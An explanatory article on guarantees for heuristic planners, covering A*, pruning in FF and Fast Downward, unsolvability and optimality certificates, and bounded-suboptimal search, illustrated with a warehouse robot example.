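# Guarantees for heuristic planners that may miss solutions

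## How does a heuristic planner work, and how can it miss solutions?

A heuristic planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using estimates of how far each option is from the goal to decide where to look. Typical tasks are steering a robot across a building or assigning parcels to vans. The methods date from around 1970. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, still a standard search algorithm, in 1968. Richard Fikes and Nilsson published STRIPS, a notation for actions that many planners still use, in 1971. In some newer systems, a neural network or a language model supplies the estimates or writes the whole plan.

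Planners need estimates because the number of possible situations grows so fast. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, note that planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form, and nobody has an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems. Estimates direct the search to the promising parts of a problem. To save more work, many planners skip some of the other parts altogether, so they miss some plans that would work. The *full solution space* is the set of all plans that would work in the task as it is, whether or not the planner can generate them. The *searched space* is the set of plans that the planner can generate, given its action list, its pruning rules and its budget of time and memory.

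### States, actions, plans and costs

In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "robot at dock". An action has three lists of facts: preconditions, which must be true before the action can take place; an add list of facts that become true afterwards; and a delete list of facts that become false. Driving from the dock to the main aisle has "robot at dock" as its precondition, adds "robot in main aisle" and deletes "robot at dock". A planning task consists of a list of actions, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A plan is any sequence of these actions that leads from the initial state to one where all the goal facts are true.

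Each action has a cost, such as minutes or energy, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. A heuristic is a function h that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from any state. The perfect heuristic h* gives the lowest actual cost of reaching the goal from that state, or infinity if the goal cannot be reached. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never exceeds h*.

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and *optimal* if no plan has a lower cost than the one it returns. In theorems about planners, these properties are relative to the task as written.

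For example, a warehouse robot might have three routes from the loading dock to the packing station. R1 takes 10 minutes and has a 4% risk of a collision, R2 takes 12 minutes with a 1% risk, and R3 takes 14 minutes with a 0.1% risk. R3 starts behind a door, and the planner's action list doesn't include going through that door. The full solution space therefore contains all three routes, but the searched space contains only R1 and R2.

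### A* on a small graph

A* treats states as points in a graph and actions as the links between them. For each state it has reached, it stores g, the lowest cost of any path found so far from the start. It then adds h, the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost to a goal, to get f = g + h, an estimate of the total cost of a plan through that state. States that A* has reached but not yet processed form the frontier. At every step, A* takes the frontier state with the lowest f, finds the states its actions lead to, and adds them to the frontier. It stops when the state it takes is a goal.

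Suppose that R1 takes 4 minutes from the dock to the main aisle and 6 more to the packing station, while R2 takes 5 minutes from the dock to a side corridor and 7 more to the packing station. The heuristic estimates the remaining time as 8 minutes from the dock, 6 from the main aisle, 4 from the side corridor and 0 from the packing station. The true remaining times are 10, 6, 7 and 0 minutes, so the heuristic is admissible, although its estimate for the side corridor is far too low.

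| Step | State taken | f = g + h | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dock | 0 + 8 = 8 | Side corridor (9), main aisle (10) |
| 2 | Side corridor | 5 + 4 = 9 | Main aisle (10), packing station by R2 (12) |
| 3 | Main aisle | 4 + 6 = 10 | Packing station by R1 (10) |
| 4 | Packing station | 10 + 0 = 10 | Search ends with R1 |

A* has a complete route to the goal after step 2. It continues because the main aisle, with an f of 10, might still lead to a route shorter than 12 minutes, and it does. If the heuristic had overestimated the main aisle at 9, the aisle's f would have been 13, and A* would have stopped with R2.

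Adding the missing door to the list would not change this result, because R3 takes 14 minutes. The omission matters if somebody asks for the route with the lowest collision risk. The planner would then return R2, the safer of the two routes it can generate, even though R2 has ten times the collision risk of R3.

On a finite graph with non-negative costs, A* is sound and complete, and with an admissible heuristic it is also optimal. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) proves all three properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Its completeness proof uses the fact that every state A* has reached is either still on the frontier or has had all its neighbours reached too. If the frontier becomes empty, A* must therefore have reached every state that can be reached from the start, so if the goal is not among them,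 no plan exists.

To show that A* finds an optimal plan, let C* be the lowest cost of any plan. Until the search ends, the frontier contains a state that lies on a lowest-cost path and has an exact g. The heuristic never overestimates, so that state's f is at most C*. A* takes the state with the lowest f first, so it cannot finish with a plan whose cost exceeds C* while that state is waiting. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael gave this argument in 1968, but they assumed without proof that every lowest-cost path still has an unprocessed state on it. Behnke and colleagues had to prove that separately.

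### Infinite graphs

The theorem applies only to finite tasks. When a task has infinitely many states, A* needs further conditions: each state has finitely many successors, every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, and a plan exists. The proofs in *GCS* (2024), which adapts A* to graphs whose points are convex regions, use the minimum step cost to show that only finitely many paths stay below any given cost, so A* eventually expands every path on the frontier. If no plan exists, the search can run forever, which *GCS* prevents by limiting path length. The lecture notes of Stein, Lettmann and Hagen (2021), in *Search Theory*, include an endless path whose steps cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total never reaches 1, so with a heuristic of zero everywhere, A* follows that path forever and never gets to a goal that costs 1.

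Hierarchical planning routinely produces infinite graphs. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) explains that a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from an abstract task, such as "deliver the parcel", and uses a given set of methods to replace it with smaller tasks until only actions remain. In general, no algorithm can decide whether an HTN problem has a solution, but the question is decidable in the totally ordered case, where every method produces a fixed sequence of tasks.

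In *How Good is Perfect?*, Yousefi, Schmautz and colleagues (2025) proved that A* is incomplete for totally ordered HTN planning even with the perfect heuristic, because of cycles that the task hierarchy creates. For example, suppose a task X has two methods. The first replaces X with a single action of cost 1, and the second replaces X with X again at no cost. Both results have an f-value of 1 under the perfect heuristic, so if A* always breaks the tie in favour of the second method, it rewrites X forever. A list of visited states prevents this particular loop. It doesn't help if the second method instead replaces X with X followed by a task that can later be removed at no cost, because each rewrite then produces a new, longer sequence that isn't on the list.

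Yousefi and colleagues examined all the domains of the most recent international planning competition. In more than half of them, A* without a visited list would be incomplete even with the perfect heuristic. With a visited list, A* might still be incomplete in roughly 40% of the domains, depending on the heuristic. A given run in a domain without the guarantee may well still find a plan. Yousefi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for the harmful cycles and suggest a way to rewrite a problem to remove them without changing its meaning, though they had not yet implemented it. Their result does not contradict the classical theorem, because the steps in a loop like the toy case have no minimum positive cost.

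### Actions missing from the model

Even on a small finite graph with a perfect search, a planner can only combine the actions on its list. R3 is a usable route through the building, but by the definition above it is not a plan for the robot's task, because the step through the door is not on the list. More computing time would not change this. Suppose the warehouse manager requires a route with a collision risk below 0.5%. The planner checks both routes in its model, finds that neither meets the requirement, and reports that no such route exists. This is true within the model but not in the actual building, and the run contains no sign of the error.

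Formal proof does not remove this gap. The planner that Behnke and colleagues verified relies on a separate program, a modified version of the planner Fast Downward, to parse the problem file and list the concrete actions. The proof covers only how the planner handles that program's output. If that program dropped an action, the verified planner would still be sound, complete and optimal for the list it received.

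Small conventions in a model can have similar effects. If a fact is on both an action's add list and its delete list, it ends up false under Hoffmann and Nebel's convention, which applies the delete list last, but true under that of Behnke and colleagues, which applies the add list last. The same list of actions can therefore have a plan under one convention and none under the other. HTN models also restrict the search space, because a sequence of actions that would achieve the desired result counts as a solution only if the methods can produce it.

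### Pruning rules and beams

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, outperformed all other fully automatic systems at the 2000 planning competition. Much of its speed comes from leaving out some of the applicable actions when it searches. To estimate the distance from a state to the goal, FF solves a relaxed version of the task in which actions delete nothing, and counts the actions in the relaxed plan. The same calculation yields a set of "helpful actions", which are the applicable actions that add at least one fact the relaxed plan needs at its first step. In one example, a robot in room A holds a ball in each of its two grippers and must take both balls to room B. It could move to room B or drop either ball. Only moving is helpful, so FF considers one action instead of three.

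FF combines this pruning with a search called enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, it searches outward, nearest states first, until it finds a state with a strictly lower estimate. It then adds the path to the plan and repeats the search from the new state, never backtracking. This is fast, but it can lead the planner into a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that, without pruning, enforced hill-climbing always succeeds on tasks that have no dead ends. They also proved that deciding whether a task has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so checking this condition first is generally impractical.

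Pruning breaks the guarantee even where there are no dead ends. Hoffmann and Nebel prove this with a small task. Fact B is true at the start, and the goal is to have both A and B true. One action achieves A directly but deletes B, and another achieves B but deletes A. The task can be solved by taking a preparatory action and then a second action that depends on it and achieves A without deleting B. But the relaxed version of the task ignores deletions, so the direct action looks sufficient and the preparatory action never counts as helpful. FF alternates between states where only A is true and states where only B is true, and pruning has removed every solution from the searched space.

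When enforced hill-climbing fails, FF starts again with greedy best-first search, which processes states in order of estimated distance to the goal, and switches off all pruning. This search is complete. In Hoffmann and Nebel's test domains, enforced hill-climbing failed on exactly the same tasks whether or not it was restricted to helpful actions, so pruning never caused a failure by itself. This evidence is somewhat weakened because they designed FF while watching its behaviour on many of the same domains, and they acknowledge a bias towards those examples.

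FF also starts the fallback only if the pruned search fails. If that search reaches the goal, FF returns the plan it found without examining any cheaper or safer plan that begins with a pruned action. Completeness guarantees only that the planner will find some plan if one exists.

Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the best-ranked states at each depth and discards the rest. In the warehouse graph, a beam that keeps one state, ranked by f, would keep the side corridor and discard the main aisle after the first step, so it would return R2. A wider beam discards fewer states, and some planners widen the beam in stages until time runs out.

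### States wrongly treated as dead ends

Even without an explicit pruning rule, a heuristic can remove plans by giving a state the value infinity, which means that the goal can't be reached from it. If the value is right, dropping the state loses no plans. Fast Downward, which won the classical track of the 2004 planning competition, drops such states although the value is sometimes wrong. Helmert (2011) explains why in *The Fast Downward Planning System*. Its causal graph heuristic breaks a task into small problems, each about one variable, such as the position of a parcel, and the variables it directly depends on, such as the positions of the vans. Even these small problems are NP-complete, so the heuristic solves them greedily. It finds the lowest-cost way to bring the variable to some value, commits to it and builds on the result. Suppose the lowest-cost way of getting a parcel to a depot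 leaves the only van at the end of a one-way road, while a higher-cost way would have left the van free. The heuristic then finds no way to complete the next leg and returns infinity, although the goal can be reached.

Fast Downward treats every state with an infinite heuristic value as a dead end. But if all the states on the frontier have infinite values, it runs a slower test that never labels a solvable state a dead end. If the test confirms that they are all dead ends, Fast Downward reports the task as unsolvable. Otherwise it restarts the search with FF's heuristic, whose infinite values are reliable because a task that has no solution even when actions delete nothing has no solution at all.

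Helmert reports that the causal graph heuristic never failed on a solvable task in practice, and that the restart was needed only for some unsolvable tasks in one benchmark domain. This is good evidence that the planner finds some plan, but weaker evidence about how many plans the search discards, because the planner restarts only when the heuristic judges every state on the frontier to be a dead end. If one of the remaining branches leads to the goal, Fast Downward returns that plan and never re-examines the states it dropped. Helmert judges from experience with benchmarks that few states are wrongly labelled dead ends, but he gives no bound on their number.

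### Time and memory

A complete algorithm can still run out of resources on a real computer. A computer has checked that the planner of Behnke and colleagues is complete, but their theorem assumes a machine with enough memory. When they tried the planner on eight small competition tasks, it crashed on four of them with a stack overflow, which means that it filled the memory set aside for nested function calls. One of those four had only 13 yes-or-no variables. Another task with 13 variables took 28.6 seconds with hmax, an admissible heuristic that looks only at the goal fact that is hardest to reach, and one with 14 variables took 1,443 seconds. Behnke and colleagues wrote the program to make the proof easy rather than to run fast, so it enumerates every possible state, and each additional variable doubles the number of states.

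Efficient implementations raise the limit considerably but don't remove it. A* normally keeps every state it has generated, and Zou, Saleem and Likhachev (2025) observe in *Attractor-based Closed List Search* that its memory use often makes it impractical on board planetary rovers, drones and embedded systems. A variant called SMA* uses a fixed amount of memory. When space runs out, it deletes the states with the highest f, and it regenerates them later if everything else turns out worse. SMA* is complete only if the memory can hold the shortest solution path, and optimal only if it can hold the shortest optimal path. Otherwise it returns the best plan that fits, or reports failure when none does. Such a failure may mean only that the memory was too small, whereas an empty frontier in A* proves that the task, as modelled, has no plan.

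## What can be proved about one plan, and what about all plans?

A planner may return a plan, return a plan and claim that no other plan has a lower cost, or report that no plan exists. A short program can check a plan because it is a single sequence of actions. The claims that no cheaper plan exists, or that no plan exists at all, cover every possible sequence of actions, including those the planner never examined. Planners contain bugs and some prune too much, so researchers have built planners that support these claims with a *certificate*, a proof that an independent program can check.

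### Checking one plan

A plan validator starts from the initial state and applies the plan's actions one at a time. Before each action, it checks that the preconditions are true. It then updates the facts and adds the action's cost to a running total. After the last action, it checks that all the goal facts are true. For R1 in the warehouse, this takes two steps and gives a total of 10 minutes. The validator needs only the task and the plan, so it doesn't matter how the planner found the plan or what it pruned. The usual tool is VAL, which Howey and Long published in 2003. Abdulaziz and Lammich later wrote a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

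The same pass can test other requirements if the model contains the necessary numbers. If the warehouse model listed a collision risk for each action, a validator could check one route against a risk limit, but it could not determine whether any other route would meet that limit.

The work grows with the length of the plan, and some plans are very long. Suppose a robot may flip 30 switches only in the order a binary counter changes its digits. The task description is short, but the only way from all switches off to all switches on takes more than a billion actions.

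### Why claims about all plans are harder to check

Grundke (2020), in *Extending SymPA with Unsolvability Certificates*, gives the example of a mail delivery task in which the address on one letter is unreadable. Anyone could check a delivery plan by running through its steps, but a planner's report that the task is unsolvable contains no steps to run through.

Planning competitions had to work around this. To discourage guessing, the rules of the first competition for proving tasks unsolvable, in 2016, disqualified a planner from a whole domain for one false report. In optimal planning competitions, organisers worked out the lowest costs in advance, using domain-specific solvers and generous computing resources, or proved lower bounds on paper. Neither method helps with a new task from an unfamiliar domain.

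Some unsolvable tasks almost certainly have no short certificate that a program can check quickly. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding that none exists. If every unsolvable task had a certificate whose size and checking time were polynomial in the size of the task, PSPACE would equal NP, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. Certificates are still useful in practice because many tasks have enough regular structure for a short proof.

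### An inductive certificate, step by step

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, introduced certificates that consist of a set of states with three properties:

- **Start:** the initial state is in the set.
- **Closure:** from any state in the set, every applicable action leads to a state in the set.
- **Goal:** the set contains no goal state.

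The robot starts inside the set, no action takes it out, and the set contains no goal, so the robot never reaches one. Conversely, if the task has no plan, the set of all reachable states has these three properties. Such a set therefore exists exactly when the task has no plan.

For a small example, suppose the warehouse has a storeroom with a locked door, and the only key hangs inside the storeroom. The robot starts at the dock, and its goal is to be in the storeroom. The model has five facts: "robot at dock", "robot in aisle", "robot in storeroom", "robot has key" and "door open". As a certificate, take the set of all states in which the last three facts are false. The initial state is in this set and no goal state is. To test closure, the checker goes through the actions:

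| Action | Preconditions | Result for states in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from dock to aisle | Robot at dock | Stays in the set, because only the robot's position between dock and aisle changes |
| Drive from aisle to dock | Robot in aisle | Stays in the set, for the same reason |
| Enter storeroom | Robot in aisle, door open | Not applicable, because the door is not open |
| Leave storeroom | Robot in storeroom | Not applicable |
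| Take key | Robot in storeroom | Not applicable |
| Unlock door | Robot in aisle, robot has key | Not applicable, because the robot has no key |

The choice of set matters. The set of all states in which the robot is outside the storeroom also contains the start and no goal, but it is not closed, because the robot can drive in when it is in the aisle and the door is open.

The valid set includes some impossible states, such as one in which the robot is at the dock and in the aisle at once. A certificate may include unreachable states, and this keeps certificates short. If the warehouse also had ten lamps that the robot could switch on and off, the number of reachable states would rise from 2 to 2,048, but the certificate would still be the condition that the same three facts are false.

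A planner often gets such a condition as a by-product of its heuristic. In the storeroom task, the three facts are exactly the ones the robot could not make true even if actions deleted nothing. Eriksson and colleagues show that whenever hmax gives a state the value infinity, the facts unreachable in this relaxed sense provide a certificate for that state. To certify a whole search, they combine all the states the search expanded with the certificates for all the states the heuristic ruled out. If every successor of an expanded state is in this collection, and no expanded state is a goal, the collection proves that the task has no plan.

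### From "no plan" to "no cheaper plan"

Proving that no cheaper plan exists requires a certificate that accounts for cost. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost spent to reach it. A *lower-bound certificate* for a bound B describes such a set and includes proofs of three lemmas. The initial state lemma is that the set contains the initial state at cost 0. The inductivity lemma is that applying an action to a pair in the set gives a pair that is also in the set, as long as the total cost stays below B. The goal lemma is that the set contains no goal state at a cost below B.

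In the warehouse graph, R1 takes 10 minutes, and this set certifies that no route takes less:

| State | Costs at which the pair is in the set |
|---|---|
| Dock | 0 or more |
| Main aisle | 4 or more |
| Side corridor | 5 or more |
| Packing station | 10 or more |

The dock at cost 0 is in the set. Driving to the main aisle adds 4 minutes and driving to the side corridor adds 5, which matches the second and third rows. The robot then reaches the packing station at a total cost of 10 or more through the main aisle and 12 or more through the side corridor, so both moves stay in the set. The packing station appears in the set only at 10 or more. If a plan costing less than 10 existed, its first pair would be in the set, and so would each later one, including the packing station at a cost below 10, which contradicts the goal lemma. No such certificate exists for a bound of 11, because the robot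 can reach the packing station through the main aisle at a total cost of exactly 10.

The set doesn't have to list every state, because an admissible heuristic can account for the states that A* never expands. If A* has found a plan of cost B and a state has heuristic value h, then no path that reaches the state at a cost of B − h or more can get to the goal for less than B. In the trace of A* on this graph, the estimate for the side corridor was 4 minutes. With B = 10, that rules out a better plan only if the robot reaches the corridor at 6 minutes or later. The robot arrives after 5, so A* had to expand the corridor. The exact estimate of 7 would have ruled out a better plan for any arrival from 3 minutes on, and A* would not have had to expand the corridor.

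Requiring a certificate also exposes a bad heuristic. If the heuristic overestimates the time remaining from the main aisle as 9 minutes, A* stops and returns R2, which takes 12 minutes. To certify that R2 is optimal, the heuristic would have to supply a proof that a robot reaching the main aisle after 3 minutes cannot finish in less than 12 minutes total. It can finish in 9, so no valid proof exists.

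Dold and colleagues write all of this as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of variables that are either 0 or 1. The facts of a state already are such variables, and the cost is written as a row of binary digits. VeriPB, an existing proof checker, can then check the lemmas. B is unknown until A* finds a plan, so A* writes its log with placeholders and fills them in at the end.

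Each heuristic needs its own kind of proof. For hmax, the planner produces a new set of pairs for every state it evaluates. Pattern databases, which store the exact costs of a simplified task that keeps only some of the facts, need one set for the whole search. Dold and colleagues conjecture that their format also covers many other techniques, including cost partitioning, which combines several admissible heuristics into a stronger one and is perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning. They leave the proof to later work.

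### What certificates cost

Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, tried two ways to certify that a plan is optimal. One turns the question into an unsolvability problem. If the best known plan costs x, they add facts to the planning task to record the cost so far and forbid any total of x or more. A proof that the modified task is unsolvable shows that the plan is optimal.

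Certifying a plan through a converted task works in principle but can take exponentially longer than finding the plan. In one example, a planner has to turn on n lights with n switches. A* with the LM-cut heuristic, which is perfect here, finds the plan after expanding n states, but has to expand 2ⁿ − 1 − n states in the converted task. For 20 lights, that is 20 expansions to find the plan and 1,048,555 to certify it. The certificate also doesn't cover the conversion, so checking the certificate would not reveal a bug in the conversion.

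The other method is a proof system that works directly with costs. For example, suppose a state that isn't a goal has two successors. Moving to the first costs 6, and reaching the goal from there costs at least 2. Moving to the second costs 4, and reaching the goal from there costs at least 5. Reaching the goal from the original state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. The planner chains such steps together until it has a lower bound for the initial state.

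Eriksson and colleagues built their methods into Fast Downward, as did Mugdan and colleagues. Both groups ran the planner on benchmark tasks, giving it 30 minutes per task and the checker four hours. In the table, blind search means A* with a heuristic of zero, and merge-and-shrink is a heuristic that solves a compressed version of the task. The figures for Mugdan and colleagues are totals for the proof system across tasks with equal and unequal action costs.

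| Experiment | Solved without a certificate | Certificate produced | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues, unsolvable tasks, hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, unsolvable tasks, merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |
| Mugdan and colleagues, optimal plans, blind search | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| Mugdan and colleagues, optimal plans, hmax | 793 | 652 | 558 |

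With hmax, a user who insisted on a checked certificate would keep about 70% of the optimal plans and 58% of the unsolvability results. All the losses came from time and memory limits, so they probably fall mostly on the harder tasks, where a wrong answer may also be more likely. The checkers found no wrong answers. Producing an optimality certificate made the planner about ten times slower on average. Blind search lost fewer tasks than hmax because it doesn't need the heuristic proofs that hmax requires for every state its estimate kept A* from expanding.

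There are no such measurements yet for Dold and colleagues' newer format. Their analysis shows that if producing proofs slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor, logging also slows A* by at most a constant factor, though this doesn't rule out a tenfold slowdown.

### Checking the answers or proving the planner correct

A certificate covers one answer to one task. The alternative is to prove once that the planner is correct for every task, as Behnke and colleagues did for A* in Lean. They call it "a devilish fallacy" to infer such correctness from a long record of validated plans, even when the algorithm also has a proof on paper, because almost every planner has some error in its code and published proofs are occasionally wrong.

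Whether the fallacy does any damage depends on how people use the planner. If a validator checks every plan before a robot acts on it, an unsound planner is a nuisance but not a danger, because the validator rejects the bad plans. A validator can't establish completeness, because it checks only the plans that the planner finds. Even a thousand valid plans are no evidence that the planner would find a plan for the next task.

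The verified planner of Behnke and colleagues stops being practical somewhere between 10 and 20 yes-or-no facts, whereas certifying planners handled hundreds of competition tasks. Certifying planners run on ordinary optimised code, since only the checker has to be trustworthy. However, a certifying planner guarantees nothing in advance. It may fail to find an answer, or run out of time while certifying one.

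AI has made proofs about planners easier to write. Aristotle, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, wrote 2,025 of the 10,377 lines in the work of Behnke and colleagues. It failed to prove that hmax is admissible until the researchers split the argument into two parts. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, gives a machine-checked proof that the certificates of Dold and colleagues are sound, and also covers their method for A*. According to the entry in the proof archive, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, Traytel steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the part up to the soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest without much interaction. Readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote such proofs, but they still have to read the definitions and theorems to check that the computer has proved what they wanted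 to know.

### The link to hardware safety

Chip designers similarly want to know whether any sequence of inputs can put a circuit into a forbidden state. Helmert and Schindler's *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* shows how to turn a planning task into such a circuit. The circuit's memory holds the current state and the cost so far, its inputs select the next action, and its forbidden states are the goal states. A plan within the cost limit is then a sequence of inputs that leads to a forbidden state, and a proof that no such plan exists is a proof that the circuit can't reach one. The paper also proves that every lower-bound certificate can be converted in polynomial time into the kind of certificate that chip designers use.

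The correspondence is useful for planning too, because the "goal" in a certificate can be something nobody wants to happen. If the storeroom in the example contained a hazard, the same three-fact certificate would prove that the robot cannot get into it. The proof doesn't depend on the planner, so it would cover every plan made from the listed actions, including plans that an incomplete planner would never generate.

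Hardware certificates leave out the proofs of the lemmas, so the checker has to find them itself, which is coNP-complete in the worst case. The certificates of Dold and colleagues include the proofs, so they can be checked in polynomial time. The difference has mattered little in practice so far. At the 2024 hardware model checking competition, the first to require certificates, checking them usually took a fraction of the time that the competing programs had needed. The checks found 21 invalid certificates. A circuit with an invalid certificate may still be safe, but the program that produced the certificate has not shown that it is. Despite the new requirement, there were significantly more competitors than in earlier years.

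### What an incomplete planner can certify

An incomplete planner can certify its plans as well as any other planner can, because validating a plan doesn't depend on how it was found. When it fails to find a plan, it usually can't prove that none exists. FF's pruned search, for instance, can fail on a task that has a solution. To turn a failure into a proof, someone would have to show that the visited states form a closed set, meaning that no action, including the pruned ones, leads out of it.

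The same holds for costs in the warehouse example, where the narrow beam search discarded the main aisle and returned R2, at 12 minutes. Suppose the planner also claimed that R2 was optimal and offered the pairs it had visited as a certificate: the dock from 0, the side corridor from 5 and the packing station from 12. The checker would try every action, including the drive from the dock to the main aisle, and find the main aisle at cost 4 missing from the set. Adding it wouldn't help, because the robot can reach the packing station from there at cost 10, below the claimed optimum of 12, so the goal lemma would fail. A checker therefore catches solutions lost to pruning, beams or false dead ends whenever those solutions would make the claim false.

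Failing to produce a certificate doesn't show that a claim is false. Partial-order reduction prunes a search by skipping different orderings of the same actions when one of them is enough. Done correctly, it doesn't discard anything the search needs. Eriksson and colleagues thought it a good candidate for certification because several of the published algorithms had turned out to be flawed. According to Helmert and Schindler, nobody has yet found an efficient way to certify it. A planner that uses it may therefore correctly report that no plan exists without having a practical way to prove it.

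A fast, incomplete planner can also look for a plan while a separate, slower program computes a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the plan's cost equals the bound, the plan is optimal, even though the planner that found it doesn't guarantee optimality. If the bound is lower, the plan's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most the difference between the plan's cost and the bound.

### Certificates and the model

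No certificate can make up for an action missing from the model. In the warehouse example, risk can be treated as a cost, measured in tenths of a percentage point and added up along the route. The manager's 0.5% limit is then 5, R1 costs 40 and R2 costs 10. The planner can produce a valid certificate that every route costs at least 10, which rules out any route below the limit. But R3, behind the door that is not in the model, costs 1. The certificate would still pass every check, because the closure test covers only the actions in the model, and using the door isn't one of them.

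A checker can catch more errors if it doesn't get the task from the planner. In the scheme of Dold and colleagues, the checker has its own copy of the task and confirms that the constraints in the proof match it, so the check would fail if the planner dropped an action while processing its input. The step before that, which turns the problem file into a list of concrete actions, can also be proved correct. Behnke and colleagues cite earlier work by Abdulaziz and Kurz that includes a verified program for it. But if the problem file leaves out the door, every program in the chain works from the same incomplete list.

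Other fields have the same gap. *RPX* (2026) describes certificates for optimisation problems that AI agents have reformulated. Each certificate proves how two numerical models are related, but someone has to check separately that the model matches the original description in words.

A claim about one plan needs a new check when an action the plan uses stops working, and a claim about all plans needs one whenever somebody finds something new that the robot can do. If somebody adds the missing door to the action list, R1 and R2 are still valid plans, but the proof that no route has a risk below 0.5% no longer holds. If somebody removes a blocked corridor from the list, plans that use it fail, but every proof that no lower-cost or safer plan exists remains valid, because removing actions cannot create new plans.

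## How much worse than optimal can the plan be?

Finding an optimal plan often takes too long. A *bounded-suboptimal* planner is given a number w of at least 1 and guarantees a plan whose cost is at most w times that of the lowest-cost plan. With w = 1.2, the plan's cost may be up to 20% higher than necessary. This lets the planner skip much of the work that A* does to rule out plans with slightly lower costs. However, the guarantee only compares the plan with the lowest-cost plan in the searched space, and a lower-cost plan may exist outside it.

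### Weighted A*

Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl published in 1970, is the best-known bounded-suboptimal method. It multiplies the heuristic h by w and ranks states by f = g + w·h. A larger w gives more weight to the estimated remaining cost, so the search favours states that look close to the goal.

In the warehouse graph with w = 1.5, the side corridor has a weighted f of 5 + 1.5 × 4 = 11, and the main aisle has 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13. Weighted A* takes the side corridor and reaches the packing station at a cost of 12. Since 12 is less than 13, it stops and returns R2 without processing the main aisle. With w = 1.2, the main aisle's weighted f is 11.2, which is below 12, so the search processes it and finds R1.

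Like the proof for A*, the proof of the bound starts from the fact that, until the search ends, the frontier contains a state n on a cheapest plan for which g(n) equals g*(n), the lowest cost of reaching n. Let C be the cost of the plan that weighted A* returns and C* the cost of a cheapest plan. The right-hand column shows the run with w = 1.5, where n is the main aisle.

| Line of the proof | Reason | Value in the example |
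|---|---|---|
| C = lowest weighted f on the frontier at the last step | The search takes the lowest value, and the state it takes is a goal, where h is 0 | 12 |
| ≤ g(n) + w·h(n) | n is still on the frontier | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| = g*(n) + w·h(n) | The g of n is exact | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| ≤ g*(n) + w·h*(n) | The heuristic is admissible | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| ≤ w·g*(n) + w·h*(n) | w is at least 1 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
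| = w·C* | n lies on a cheapest plan | 15 |

The second line fails if pruning has removed every state on the cheapest plans, because there is then no n on the frontier. The fourth line fails if the heuristic overestimates, but a known limit on the overestimate still gives a weaker bound. For example, if h never exceeds 1.1 times the true remaining cost, the same steps give a bound of 1.1·w.

The argument carries over to some other measures of cost. *Scalable Algorithms with Provable Optimality Bounds for the Multiple Watchman Route Problem* (2026) applies it to a team of robots whose cost is the time at which the last robot finishes. The planner calculates a weighted f for each robot and ranks joint states by the largest. Each robot's weighted f is at most w times its ordinary f, so the largest weighted f is at most w times the largest ordinary f.

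The classic proofs also assume that a state's estimate never changes, but some planners improve their heuristic during the search. Christen, Pommerening and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* that several such planners had relied on A* proofs that didn't cover them. They extend the definition of admissibility to require that the estimate never exceed the true cost, whatever information the search has gathered, and give conditions under which A* remains optimal. The existing planners they examined fit their framework.

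### What a looser bound saves

*Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (Shperberg, Morad and colleagues, 2025) measures how much work different values of w save. It compares weighted A* with WBAE*, a new algorithm that searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet.

When the forward search reaches a state, it has found a path there from the start with cost g, and a second heuristic estimates the same cost. The difference d between g and this estimate indicates how far the heuristic underestimates in that part of the graph. WBAE* ranks states by g + w·h + λ·d, where λ sets how much the difference counts. It stops when it has a plan whose cost is no higher than the average of the lowest values on its two frontiers. Shperberg and colleagues prove that this plan costs at most w times the optimum for any λ up to w.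 Their proof requires a *consistent* heuristic, one whose estimate never drops by more than an action's cost when that action is taken.

The table shows the average number of states each algorithm expanded on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 frame. The figures for WBAE* use λ = 1/w².

| w | Weighted A* | WBAE* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 3 million |
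| 1.1 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 1.2 | 3 million | 449,000 |
| 1.5 | 320,000 | 143,000 |
| 2 | 41,000 | 34,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

Raising w from 1 to 2 cut the work of weighted A* by a factor of nearly 400. Searching from both ends helped most when w was close to 1, where most of the effort goes into proving that no other plan is much better. But on a task of sorting 18 pancakes by flipping stacks of them, with a very accurate heuristic and w = 10, weighted A* expanded 23 states, while WBAE*, which searches from both ends, expanded 36.

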